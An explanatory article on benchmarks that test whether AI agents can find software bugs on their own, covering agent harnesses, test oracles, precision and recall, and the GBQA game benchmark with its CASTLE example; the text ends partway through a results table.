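# Can AI agents find software bugs on their own? Benchmarks in interactive environments, and why finding bugs is harder than writing or fixing code

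## What it means for an agent to find a bug by itself

A software bug is program behaviour that contradicts the program's specification or a clear expectation that its interface creates. Before anyone can repair a bug, somebody has to notice it, such as a tester before release or a customer whose order goes wrong afterwards. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large part of new code and repair many of the bugs that people describe to them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether these models can also notice bugs in running programs without being told about them.

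Most benchmarks that test whether agents can find bugs on their own date from 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In these benchmarks, researchers take a game, app or website with known bugs, let a model operate it, and count how many of those bugs it reports without hints about what to look for. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), which uses 30 small games, reports that the best model tested found 48% of the bugs.

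Whether agents can find bugs by themselves matters in practice because code now arrives faster than people can check it. In most software companies, a change enters the shared code only after a colleague has read and approved it, a step known as code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who were already working before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 40% encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% encountered it less often. One developer described an AI-written fix that disrupted the way people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had entered the shared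 code.

Those are impressions from a single company, but Meta's own logs show a similar pattern. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that over one year, the lines of code in a typical human-submitted change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. These figures don't measure how many more bugs reach users, but they suggest that reading every change can't scale much further as a check. Having AI do the reading may not be enough, because Newman and colleagues found no sign that developers who used AI for review had less trouble keeping up. Another kind of check is to have an agent try out the finished program as a customer would.

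### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

For example, an online shop might offer 10% off orders of $50 or more. A customer puts a $40 lamp and a $20 mug in the basket, and the total correctly shows $54. When the customer removes the mug, the total should be $40, but the shop shows $36 because the program applies the discount when the basket reaches $50 and never checks again.

A model could work on this shop's software in four ways. It could **write the program**, for example when someone asks for a basket that takes 10% off orders of $50 or more. The model then has a description of what the code should do from the start, though it may well introduce the bug itself.

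The model could **repair a reported bug**. A customer has complained, "I took the mug out and still got the discount." The model receives this complaint with the code and returns a patch (a set of edits). *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 2,294 cases from open-source Python projects. In each case, someone had posted an issue, typically a bug report or a feature request, and the developers had later resolved it. A patch succeeds if it passes the case's tests, including at least one that failed before the developers' fix. A person has already found and described the problem before the model starts.

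The task depends on that description so much that a poor one can make it infeasible. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses in which OpenAI found such tasks even in later, more carefully curated versions of the benchmark.

The model could also **write a test that reproduces the reported bug**. Given the same complaint, it writes a short program that adds the lamp and the mug, removes the mug and checks that the total is $40. The test fails on the faulty code, where the total is $36, and passes on the repaired code. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) converted the SWE-bench cases into tasks of this sort. A set of tests counts as a success only if at least one goes from failing to passing and none fails on the repaired code, which excludes tests that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a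 typo. Systems that did well at repair generally did well at this too, but success in repairing a particular bug was not correlated with success in reproducing it. Mündler and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct tasks of different difficulty.

Finally, the model could **discover the bug**. It gets the shop's address and an instruction such as "test this site and report anything that is wrong", with no mention of discounts. It has to put more than $50 of items in the basket, take something out, look at the total, and realise that $36 is wrong. A tester who only adds items will miss the bug. The model also has to decide when to stop looking, because nobody has told it that there is a bug.

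An agent can find a bug without running the program. Li and colleagues give an agent a list of source files, at least one of which contains a bug, and ask it to find and fix what is wrong without a bug report. The main benchmarks in this area mostly make the agent use the program instead, which requires some infrastructure.

### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own receives text, and often images, and returns text. It cannot click a button. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Many agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". At each step, the model chooses its next action based on its context, the record of what it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* added a second kind of action called a thought, which is text that joins the context and can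 influence later choices but doesn't change the outside world or return a new observation.

In the shop, the loop might start with the agent observing a basket with a lamp, a mug and a total of $54. The agent writes a thought that removing the mug leaves $40, which is under $50, so the discount should disappear. It clicks "remove" beside the mug and observes a total of $36. It then notes that $36 is $40 less 10%, so the discount is still there. The first thought matters because $36 looks like an ordinary total, and without that thought the agent would have had nothing to compare it with.

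Yao and colleagues tried the method on a text game about household chores and on a simulated shopping site. Its success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of systems trained specifically for such tasks. On question-answering tasks, a characteristic failure was that the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A tester with a limited number of actions would waste some of them this way.

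Researchers call the software that runs all this the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in the agent except the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides it into three procedures: one builds the context that the model sees, another carries out the chosen action and collects the observation, and a third decides when the session ends.

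All of them can affect which bugs an agent finds. A long session produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten the record, and if it drops the line about the $50 threshold, the agent can no longer tell that the total is wrong. If the harness passes on only the text of a page, the agent cannot notice that a picture covers the "pay" button. Stopping rules usually include a step budget, the number of actions an agent may take before the researchers score its reports. The harness that Jiang and colleagues built for their games summarises older steps, carries notes over from one session to the next, and has the model compare each result with what it expected. So a benchmark score listed under only a model's name applies to that model in one particular harness, and the same model might do noticeably better or worse in another.

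### The environment and the trajectory

The program under test is the agent's environment. Jiang and colleagues describe a game environment with four parts, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *s₀*), and the same description fits the shop. *S* is the set of states the program can be in; a state of the shop includes the contents of the basket and whether the discount is on. *A* is the set of actions the agent can take, such as adding or removing an item. *T* is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state. *s₀* is the starting state, which in the shop is an empty basket.

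In this notation, the shop's bug is a difference between the program's transition function and the one implied by the shop's promise to its customers. The two functions agree almost everywhere, but they differ when the basket holds $50 or more, the discount is on, and the customer removes enough to bring the total under $50. To discover the bug, the agent must bring the program into such a state, take that action, and recognise that the result differs from what the promise implies. The agent has a partial view of the state, because the shop's record that it has granted a discount is on the server and the agent sees only a total.

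A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a session to its end. In practice, researchers keep the agent's observations, its actions and usually its thoughts. If an agent files no report about the discount, researchers can check the trajectory to see whether it never removed anything from a basket or had $36 on the screen and moved on, two failures that need quite different remedies.

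Interactive environments were common in AI research before anyone used them to test whether agents can find bugs. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks for web navigation and tool use treat the environment as correct and measure whether the agent completes a task in it. For example, an agent told to buy a lamp has no reason to check whether the $36 it is charged is correct.

### Knowing that something is wrong

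An oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an observed behaviour is wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and responses. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no answer for some sequences.

The survey by Barr and colleagues sorts oracles by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from. It can come from a formal specification or from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the shop that computed the total correctly. Some failures take hardly any knowledge to recognise. A page crash when the customer removes the mug would be wrong in nearly any program, and the survey calls this an implicit oracle. When none of these is available, a human who knows roughly how shops behave has to judge. A language model testing an unfamiliar app often has to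 judge in the same way, using background knowledge and what the interface indicates should happen. Some benchmarks help by supplying a test basis, which is a written list of the app's correct behaviours.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A tester with an unsound oracle accepts the incorrect $36. A tester with an incomplete one reports the correct $54 as a bug, perhaps after missing the line about the discount. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete, so we should expect any tester, human or otherwise, to make some errors of each kind.

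### Counting what the tester found

Researchers score a tester's reports against a list of known bugs, called the reference set, which rarely includes every bug present. Because testers word their reports freely, researchers often use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether a given report describes a given bug on the list.

Suppose a program has 12 known bugs and a tester files 10 reports. Six of the reports are correct, each describing a different bug on the list. Recall is the share of the known bugs that the tester reported:

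recall = 6 / 12 = 50%

Precision is the share of the tester's reports that count as correct:

precision = 6 / 10 = 60%

Either figure is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A tester who files 200 reports and happens to cover all 12 bugs with 12 of them has a recall of 100% and a precision of 6%. For that reason many researchers also give F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

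F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 55%

The tester with 200 reports gets an F1 of about 11%. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless use recall as their main measure, because they argue that a missed bug may reach users, whereas a person can throw out a mistaken report with fairly little effort. That seems reasonable when there are ten reports to check, but less so when there are 200.

Precision and recall both depend on which reports count as correct. Suppose two of the tester's four rejected reports describe real bugs that weren't on the list. Precision stays at 60% if only listed bugs count, but rises to 80% (8 of 10 reports) if any real bug counts. Recall is still 50% against the original list, but rises to 57% (8 of 14 bugs) if the researchers add the two bugs to it.

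## Why finding bugs might be harder than writing code: the arguments

A model that writes the code for the shop's basket starts from a description of the discount and can stop when the basket matches it, while a tester starts with a shop that seems to work. Jiang and colleagues think finding bugs is harder than writing or fixing code because nobody tells the agent what is wrong, the program has too many possible states to try them all, and the agent often has no specification to compare the program with. All three reasons seem right, but some of these difficulties also affect people and models that write code.

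### The goal is open

A model that repairs a reported bug can stop once the tests pass, but an agent that looks for unreported bugs gets no such signal. The shop might contain no bugs or twenty, so an agent that has found three can't tell whether to keep going.

Writing code can be similarly open-ended, though. A request for "a basket that takes 10% off orders of $50 or more" doesn't cover customers who remove items, so a good programmer has to think of that case unprompted. Part of the apparent difference comes from scoring. A programmer who overlooks the case can still pass if no test removes an item, while a tester who overlooks it has a recall of 0% if it causes the shop's only bug. If programmers only got credit for bug-free programs, writing code would look much harder.

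### The search is large

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considers a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

In an app, the result of an action can depend on everything the user did before. Suppose an app offers 10 actions at every step, and a bug appears only after one exact sequence of five. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 such sequences, so random play hits the right one once in 100,000 tries on average. A session of 500 random actions contains 496 runs of five consecutive actions, so it has about a 0.5% chance of triggering the bug. If the bug needed eight exact actions, the chance on each try would be one in 100 million.

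A competent tester who has read the shop's promise will suspect that mistakes cluster around $50, and will mostly add and remove items near that total instead of acting at random. If this leaves two sensible actions at each step, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences. A budget of 500 steps allows 100 attempts of five actions each, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. A written specification helps partly because testers can draw hypotheses like this one from it. A bad hypothesis can do harm, since an agent that spends the whole session on the payment form will never remove the mug.

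The example also exaggerates the problem by requiring one exact sequence. In the shop, any items will trigger the bug as long as their total reaches $50 and then drops below it. Testers exploit this by sorting inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should handle in the same way, and trying one member of each. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that such tests can even complete a proof, if somebody first proves that a program that handles one member correctly will handle the whole class correctly. The classes are hard to choose, because inputs that look the same may need separate tests. In this shop, a $40 basket that once held $60 of goods gets a discount, while a $40 basket that never reached $50 gets none.

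Finding bugs might be harder than writing code because the tester usually lacks feedback along the way. A half-finished program may pass some of its tests, whereas the first four actions of a five-action sequence that triggers a bug can look normal. The large number of possible action sequences doesn't by itself make finding bugs harder. The number of possible programs is also enormous, and models write working ones because they have learned from existing code what tends to work. They could presumably learn in the same way which actions tend to expose bugs.

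In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied this search by giving models a programming contest problem and a wrong solution, and asking for an input on which the solution fails. The problem statement specifies exactly what a correct program must do, and the model can read the faulty code. The researchers excluded 58 of 403 wrong solutions (14%) as too easy because random inputs, generated for up to a minute, broke them. They also removed some solutions with deliberately planted traps, which left 324. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of these, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. When the researchers also supplied a correct solution, its success rate was still only 9.3%.

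The gap between 9% and nearly half probably overstates the difference between the two skills. Sinha and colleagues prioritized wrong solutions that had passed all of the contest's original tests, so many of the bugs were unusually well hidden. The models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones. Still, the result suggests that search can be the main obstacle even when the program's intended behavior is undisputed.

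### The oracle is missing

An agent that has removed the mug and sees $36 still has to realise that $36 is wrong. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically and had made significant advances, but these methods can't be used to tell whether the program responds to those inputs correctly. Crashes are an exception because they are easy to recognise as failures. Programs called fuzzers feed software large numbers of random inputs and watch for a crash, so they would miss the wrong discount, which doesn't cause one.

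Without a formal specification, a tester can turn to the documentation, which Barr and colleagues describe as often partial and ambiguous. Even the shop's one-line promise doesn't settle whether a $52 basket that costs $46.80 after the discount still counts as "$50 or more", though most people would say it does.

Where there is no documentation either, an agent has to infer what the program should do, and the most readily available evidence is the program's current behaviour, which includes the bug. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a study of 24 Java projects, found that tests written by language models mainly capture a program's actual behaviour rather than its intended behaviour.

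Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often LLM-written tests treat a bug as correct behavior. They injected bugs into 145 past changes to three open-source projects, choosing only bugs that the project's own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each changed version without seeing the correct one. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of these tests passed on the buggy code and failed on the correct code, so they would fail once somebody fixed the bug. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the bug by failing on the buggy code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

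The procedure made this outcome likely. Following common practice in automated test writing, the researchers had the model revise each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the code being tested. The figures therefore show how a model performs when it treats the program's existing behavior as correct. An agent told to look for bugs would have a reason to investigate a failing test instead of revising it, and might do considerably better.

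It might also have a better oracle. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library, without any code. The models' checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the buggy program. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers derived each requirement from the difference between the buggy and the repaired code, so each one described the behaviour that had gone wrong. A tester with a real specification must work out which of its many sentences the program violates.

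Seeing the code can lead a model to copy a bug, but it can also help the model work out what the program is for. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) gave models buggy code and an input that triggers the bug, and asked them to write the missing check. Their checks exposed bugs more reliably when the models saw more of the surrounding code. The researchers supplied the triggering input, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would have found it.

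### Why caution costs recall

An uncertain oracle also produces false alarms, which can make up a large share of an agent's reports even when the error rate is low. For example, if an agent takes 500 steps in a game with four bugs (roughly the average in the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built) and wrongly flags 1% of those steps, it files five false reports. Even if it also finds all four bugs, its precision is 4/9, or about 44%, because steps at which nothing is wrong far outnumber bugs.

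If the agent instead reports only what it is very sure about, its false reports fall from five to one, but it also dismisses two of the four bugs as probably intended. Precision rises to 2 / 3 = 67%, and recall falls from 100% to 50%. These numbers are invented, and a real agent might repeat a single misunderstanding many times and report it once. But a trade-off like this is hard to avoid if some real bugs look less suspicious than some intended features. A total of $36 looks ordinary, while a game merchant who doubles every price at night looks like a bug but may be part of the design.

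The agent could check each suspicion before reporting it. In the harness of Jiang and colleagues, it tries to reproduce the problem and reports it only if its confidence passes a threshold. This should catch slips such as a misread number, but it helps less with misunderstandings. An agent that missed the line about the discount can reproduce the correct $54 total repeatedly and become more confident each time that the shop is undercharging.

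*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) measured a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. It studied language models that turn descriptions of decision problems into equations for a solver, which sometimes encode the wrong problem. One set of checks, derived from the mathematics of such problems, flagged none of the correct models but caught only 56.1% of the core errors. A tester that relied on a tuned threshold flagged 54.9% of the correct models.

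Agents that write their own checkers also tend to raise false alarms. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to decide whether a solution to a task was valid, using only the information available to someone solving it. In all 36 configurations, the checkers were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections that the researchers analysed came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, and the researchers linked these rejections to requirements that the task didn't justify. The tests that Charoosaei and colleagues studied accepted wrong behaviour instead, probably because their expected results came from the finished code, whereas the checkers in *VerifierBench* relied on a model's reading of the task.

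### Is checking easier than producing?

A common view in AI research is that many tasks are much easier to check than to do, which would make testing the easy part of software development. Jason Wei (2025) argues for this view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works.

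Wei doesn't claim this always holds. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Wei also notes that good test cases make code quick to check, but someone has to prepare them first.

The Instagram example depends on what "works" means. A layperson will notice within a minute if the photos don't load. The same person might buy a lamp and a mug in the shop, see the correct total of $54, and conclude that the shop works too, when they only know that the parts they tried work.

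John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, disputes the general claim that checking is easier than solving in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth thinks the intuition comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It isn't very surprising that checking is easier than solving among problems chosen for being easy to check. The post's counterexample is programs that eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

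One reply to the post is that a customer doesn't need such a procedure, because they can return a program that might not stop and ask for one that obviously does. That is a good answer for someone ordering new software, but a tester usually has to test the shop as it is. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the more everyday example of a contractor who returns a large chunk of code. Stating formally what the code should do, so that a tool can check it, may take as much work as writing it. A reader suggested that this is because people who write code can stay within what they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever code they are given.

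Separating the tasks resolves much of the disagreement. Let *P*(*w*) be what the program does after a sequence of actions *w*, and *E*(*w*) what it should do. A bug report asserts that *P*(*w*) ≠ *E*(*w*) for one particular *w*. Checking the report means repeating those actions and comparing the result with *E*(*w*), which is usually easy if people agree on what *E*(*w*) is. Another reply to Wentworth's first post makes the point that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one.

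To find a bug, a tester must produce a suitable *w*, which is a counterexample to the claim that the program is correct. The principle that checking is easier than producing therefore applies to whoever checks the bug report, and gives no reason to expect the tester's own job to be easy.

Showing that the program has no bugs is harder still, because it requires showing that *P*(*w*) = *E*(*w*) for every *w*. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Exceptions include functions with so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. For anything larger, Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. An agent can attempt this if it reads the source code, but not if it only clicks through the app. Even a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, as Wayne stresses. If the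 specification never mentions removing items, the shop could conform to it and still charge $36.

None of this establishes how hard finding bugs is compared with writing code, because that depends on how much the programmer and the tester each have to get right. In the exchange under Wentworth's first post, one side argued that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. The other side replied that authors don't have to avoid every problem either. For software, a fair comparison would hold the programmer and the tester to similar standards, and writing a program that passes its tests is a more lenient standard than finding every bug on a list.

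There is some direct evidence that models are better at checking solutions than at producing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly, according to human annotators, was higher than the share it had got right when writing the solution. However, a model that approved every step without reading it would get equal scores, because it would judge correctly only the steps that were right, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval. They were also given each step to judge, so they never had to search for possible errors.

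Wei's essay suggests that models might also be worse at finding bugs because it is harder to train them to do it, which has little to do with how hard the task itself is. Wei proposes that AI is easier to train on a task when attempts at it are easier to check. A test suite can score a repair in seconds, but scoring an open-ended bug hunt requires a program whose bugs somebody has already catalogued and a way to match free-form reports against the catalogue. Jiang and colleagues also attribute part of the models' weakness to a scarcity of training in quality assurance. If they are right, the gap could shrink considerably as such training becomes more common.

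### What experiments can test

If the size of the search is an obstacle, a larger step budget should raise recall, especially for bugs that need long sequences of actions. If an agent stops finding bugs long before its budget runs out, while many bugs remain, it has some other problem, and may be repeating the same actions or encountering bugs without recognising them.

Giving the agent a specification should raise recall too, but the increase would be weaker evidence about the cause, because a specification both suggests where to look and defines correct behavior. Researchers need the trajectories to separate these two effects, by checking whether an agent without the specification ever triggered the bug.

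A clear oracle, such as a crash or an explicit rule that the program must never break, should raise recall for bugs the agent already triggers but fails to recognise. It should do little for bugs the agent never triggers, which may be why the correct solutions helped so little in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. A description of the bug makes every stage much easier, so it should help more than any of these.

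## A benchmark of 30 games with 124 verified bugs

*GBQA*, which Jiang and colleagues published in April 2026, is a first test of two of these predictions. They ran each agent with budgets of 50 to 500 steps per game, both with and without the game's design documents and source code. More steps and more information helped, but no model found half of the 124 bugs. How well these results apply to finding bugs in general depends partly on where the bugs came from.

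### How the games and the list of bugs came about

A team of language-model agents, organised like a small game studio, built the games. A producer agent chooses the genre, story, core mechanics and visual style and writes them up as a proposal. Three other agents lead the design, programming and art teams. Each leader splits the proposal into small tasks, works out which tasks depend on others, and starts worker agents to do them. The leader checks each worker's submission against the proposal, accepts it or asks for changes, and shuts the worker down once the task is complete.

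The producer's instructions call for games that suit testing. Each game has one way to win and at least one goal that takes several dependent steps. The producer is encouraged to use mechanics such as locks, inventories and delayed effects, and discouraged from using heavy physics, chance events and open sandbox play. Without chance events, the same commands always give the same result, so a tester can reproduce any bug they have triggered. This is often harder in ordinary apps, because some of their bugs depend on timing or on what other users are doing.

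The games run as web applications, but the agent never sees the web page. It sends commands to the game's server, which replies with text and a summary of the current state, such as the room, the exits and the player's inventory. Jiang and colleagues say these replies are equivalent to what a human tester perceives on the page. The agent therefore doesn't have to find the right button, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would notice a broken layout or a garbled picture.

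The bugs come from the next stage, in which a testing agent plays the first version of a game and reports whatever looks wrong. If it reports fewer problems than a set threshold, the builder adds features, interactions or story branches and the agent tests again, until there are enough reports. The builder also ensures that at least one route through the game works from start to finish, so a player may well win without noticing anything wrong.

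Three professional quality-assurance engineers then reviewed the 378 candidate reports. They replayed each one with the design specification at hand and accepted it only if they could trigger the behaviour reliably, the behaviour contradicted the specification or a clear expectation set by the interface, and the cause was the game itself rather than an ambiguous command or a poor strategy. A door that stays shut because the player lacks the key is not a bug, and neither is a puzzle that is merely confusing. The engineers settled disagreements by majority vote and accepted 124 reports, rejecting the other 254.

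To measure how well the engineers agreed, Jiang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares their disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The engineers' labels had an alpha of 0.901, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. About a third of the reports were valid, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would disagree on about 44% of them. With an alpha of 0.901, any two engineers disagreed on only about 4%. This fits the argument that a bug report is fairly easy to check once somebody has written it and there is a specification to compare it with.

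The engineers judged the reports but didn't look for more bugs, so every bug on the list is one that a language-model agent had already noticed. Suppose a game contains eight bugs and the testing agent noticed four. Another agent then finds two of those four and one of the others. Its recall is 2/4 = 50% against the list, but 3/8 = 38% against all the bugs in the game. If language models tend to overlook the same bugs, *GBQA* makes agents look better than they are. The effect would probably be largest for an agent that runs on the same model as the testing agent. Jiang and colleagues don't name that model. On the other hand, no bug on the list is impossible for agents to find, because an agent has already found each one.

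The builder applies the threshold before the engineers have checked any reports, so false alarms count towards it. If a testing agent raises many of them, the builder will soon stop adding to a game that may still be simple. The average game ended up with about 13 reports, of which about four were accepted bugs.

The bugs in *GBQA* arose by accident while agents wrote and extended the games. In the procedure that Jiang and colleagues describe, no agent sets out to break a particular feature. Even so, descriptions of *GBQA* often call its bugs "injected", which usually means that somebody put them into a working program on purpose. The word appears in the abstract by Jiang and colleagues on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in a survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

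*GameXpert-Bench* (2026) uses bugs that are injected in the usual sense. Each task contains between 19 and 27 bugs, and the benchmark's creators check that no injected bug hides another. Researchers who inject bugs know everything they have broken, even if no tester notices it. *GBQA* lacks such a complete list, but its bugs are mistakes that language models made while programming. A company that relies on AI-written code needs to catch those mistakes, and injected bugs may not resemble them.

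### The castle and its three bugs

The engineers also graded each bug by how hard it is to find through play, regardless of how hard it would be to fix. An easy bug is visible from a single action or observation. A medium bug takes a short chain of actions and some reasoning about a local rule, such as how a lock works. A hard bug has a consequence that appears long after its cause, so the tester must track events across several rooms or a long stretch of play.

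Jiang and colleagues describe one game in detail, a text adventure called CASTLE set in a haunted manor. The player starts in the hall, where the exit is sealed, and wins by finding three fragments of a key, combining them and unlocking the door.

| Room | How the player gets in | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Start of the game | Sealed door, matches, candlestick |
| Corridor | From the hall | Portrait, torch bracket |
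| Bedroom | From the corridor | Diary, bedside drawer with a small key |
| Kitchen | From the hall | Stove, bucket, ladder |
| Storage | From the hall, with the small key | Key fragment, oil lamp, rope, toolbox |
| Library | From the corridor | Scroll, books, clue to the attic chest |
| Attic | From the library, with the ladder | Telescope, chest, key fragment |
| Basement | From the hall; the player needs a light to search it | Wine barrels, iron door, key fragment |

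Room descriptions should mention only what the player can currently see, and the player can carry at most six items. The engineers accepted three bugs in this game.

The hidden-key bug is in the bedroom. The room's description mentions the small key while the drawer that contains it is still closed. An agent can expose the bug with three commands by walking to the corridor, walking on to the bedroom and looking around. It must look before opening the drawer, because the description can legitimately mention the key once the drawer is open. The agent must also remember that it hasn't opened the drawer, and suspect a bug when the description reveals what is inside. An agent trying to win might treat the description as a useful hint.

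The dropped-item bug affects anything the player can carry. If the player takes an item to another room, drops it and looks around, the room's description leaves the item out, even though the game has recorded the move. Doing this with the matches in the corridor takes four commands. To find the bug, the agent has to remember what it dropped and notice that the description doesn't mention it, and an omission is easier to overlook than a strange sentence. A player also has little reason to drop anything early on, though the six-item limit may eventually make it necessary.

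The two-fragment bug lets the player assemble the exit key from any two of its three fragments, although the design requires all three. One way to get two fragments is to fetch the small key from the bedroom, unlock the storage room, take the fragment and the oil lamp, light the lamp and search the basement for another fragment, which takes roughly 15 commands. The agent then has to try combining the two fragments, although a sensible player would look for the third. An agent that collects all three before combining them will get the key and see nothing wrong, because a correct game would do the same.

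To expose the two-fragment bug, an agent has to attempt something that ought to fail. It also has to know that the key has three parts, or its success will look normal. It can read this in the design documents if it has them, and otherwise has to learn it from the game. The shop's discount bug was similarly hidden, because a customer who only added items to the basket would always see correct totals.

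Someone who knew where to look could trigger all three bugs in about 25 commands, half of the smallest budget that Jiang and colleagues allowed. An agent that misses them with 500 steps had enough time to walk around the castle, so it either didn't try the right commands or didn't recognise the results as bugs.

The difficulty labels are somewhat unreliable. The hidden-key bug is labeled easy in the list of CASTLE's bugs but medium in the worked example in the engineers' instructions. Either label is defensible, since the instructions give an obviously wrong room description as an example of an easy bug and a rule about what is visible in a container as an example of a medium one. The list's easy label for the two-fragment bug is harder to justify, because the bug takes far more than one action to reach. When agents found and repaired CASTLE's bugs in a demonstration, the testing agent reported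 this one last. The alpha of 0.901 doesn't show that the difficulty labels are reliable, because it measures only whether the engineers agreed that something was a bug.

None of the three bugs is hard under either labelling. An invented example of a hard bug is a lamp that stops counting as a light source once the player drops it and picks it up again. The agent might drop the lamp in the kitchen, pick it up, and find 40 commands later that it can't see in the basement. To recognize this as a bug, it would have to work out that it had already met every condition for seeing in the dark.

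### How the agent tests a game

All the models ran in the same harness. It uses the *ReAct* loop of thoughts and actions, and adds a check after every action. Let *oₜ* be what the agent observes at step *t*, *aₜ* the action it takes, and *D* the documents it has, if any. The agent works out what it should see next, written *ôₜ₊₁*, and compares this with what it does see:

*ôₜ₊₁* = predict(*oₜ*, *aₜ*, *D*)

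*δₜ* = compare(*ôₜ₊₁*, *oₜ₊₁*)

The language model predicts the game's next text, compares it with the actual text, and decides whether the difference *δₜ* is an anomaly. For example, suppose the agent drops the matches in the corridor and looks around. It predicts a description that mentions a portrait, a torch bracket and some matches. The actual description leaves out the matches, so *δₜ* is the missing matches.

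The prediction is the agent's oracle. If the agent has documents, it can base the prediction on the specification. Otherwise, it has to rely on what the game has revealed so far and on general knowledge of how such games work. The formula bases the prediction only on the latest observation, which would not be enough to detect the faulty lamp. The agent's actual prompt also includes its recent steps and a summary of earlier ones, and it could hardly find a hard bug without them.

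When the agent notices an anomaly, it first writes down a hypothesis: the action that triggered the problem, what happened, what should have happened and what kind of rule the game may have broken. It then tries to reproduce the problem, perhaps by dropping the candlestick in the kitchen. Finally, it gives the hypothesis a confidence score based on how reliably the problem recurs and how far the behaviour departs from what the agent expected. It files a report if the score is above a threshold. A bug like the hidden key might score low, because the description only contains a few extra words. Reproducing a problem also takes commands, which presumably use up part of the step budget.

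The prompt states that the agent's job is to expose bugs, not to finish the game quickly. It also lists types of bug to look for, such as inconsistencies in the game's state and violations of the intended order of progress, but gives no guidance about particular bugs. One listed type, "undocumented command behavior", could mislead the agent. The engineers' instructions excluded any report that depends on a command outside the documented set, so an agent that tries such commands is looking for bugs that can't be among the verified ones.

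The harness has two forms of memory. Within a session, the agent keeps its most recent steps in full and replaces older ones with summaries of where it has been, what it has picked up, what it has triggered and which suspicions are still open. The summaries are meant to preserve cause and effect, for instance that an event became possible after the player took a certain item. At the end of a session, the agent writes notes for the next one, listing the areas it has explored, the bugs it has confirmed, the branches it hasn't tried and what to test first. In CASTLE, for example, a note that the agent hasn't yet tried combining only two fragments would be very useful in the next session.

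After the agent finishes, a judge compares each report with the list of bugs for that game. It considers the symptom, the expectation the game violated, the conditions for reproducing the problem and the game mechanic involved. Its ratings correlated closely with those of human evaluators. A report can match at most one bug, so an agent that describes two bugs in one report gets credit for only one.

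### What more steps and more information achieved

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best results in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before responding. The table shows how many of the 124 bugs it found. As a player, it had only the information visible in the game. In what Jiang and colleagues call quality assurance mode, it also had the design documents and source code.

| Information available | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
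|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the game, as a player | 21 (17%) | 29 (23%) | 36 (29%) | 44 (35%) |
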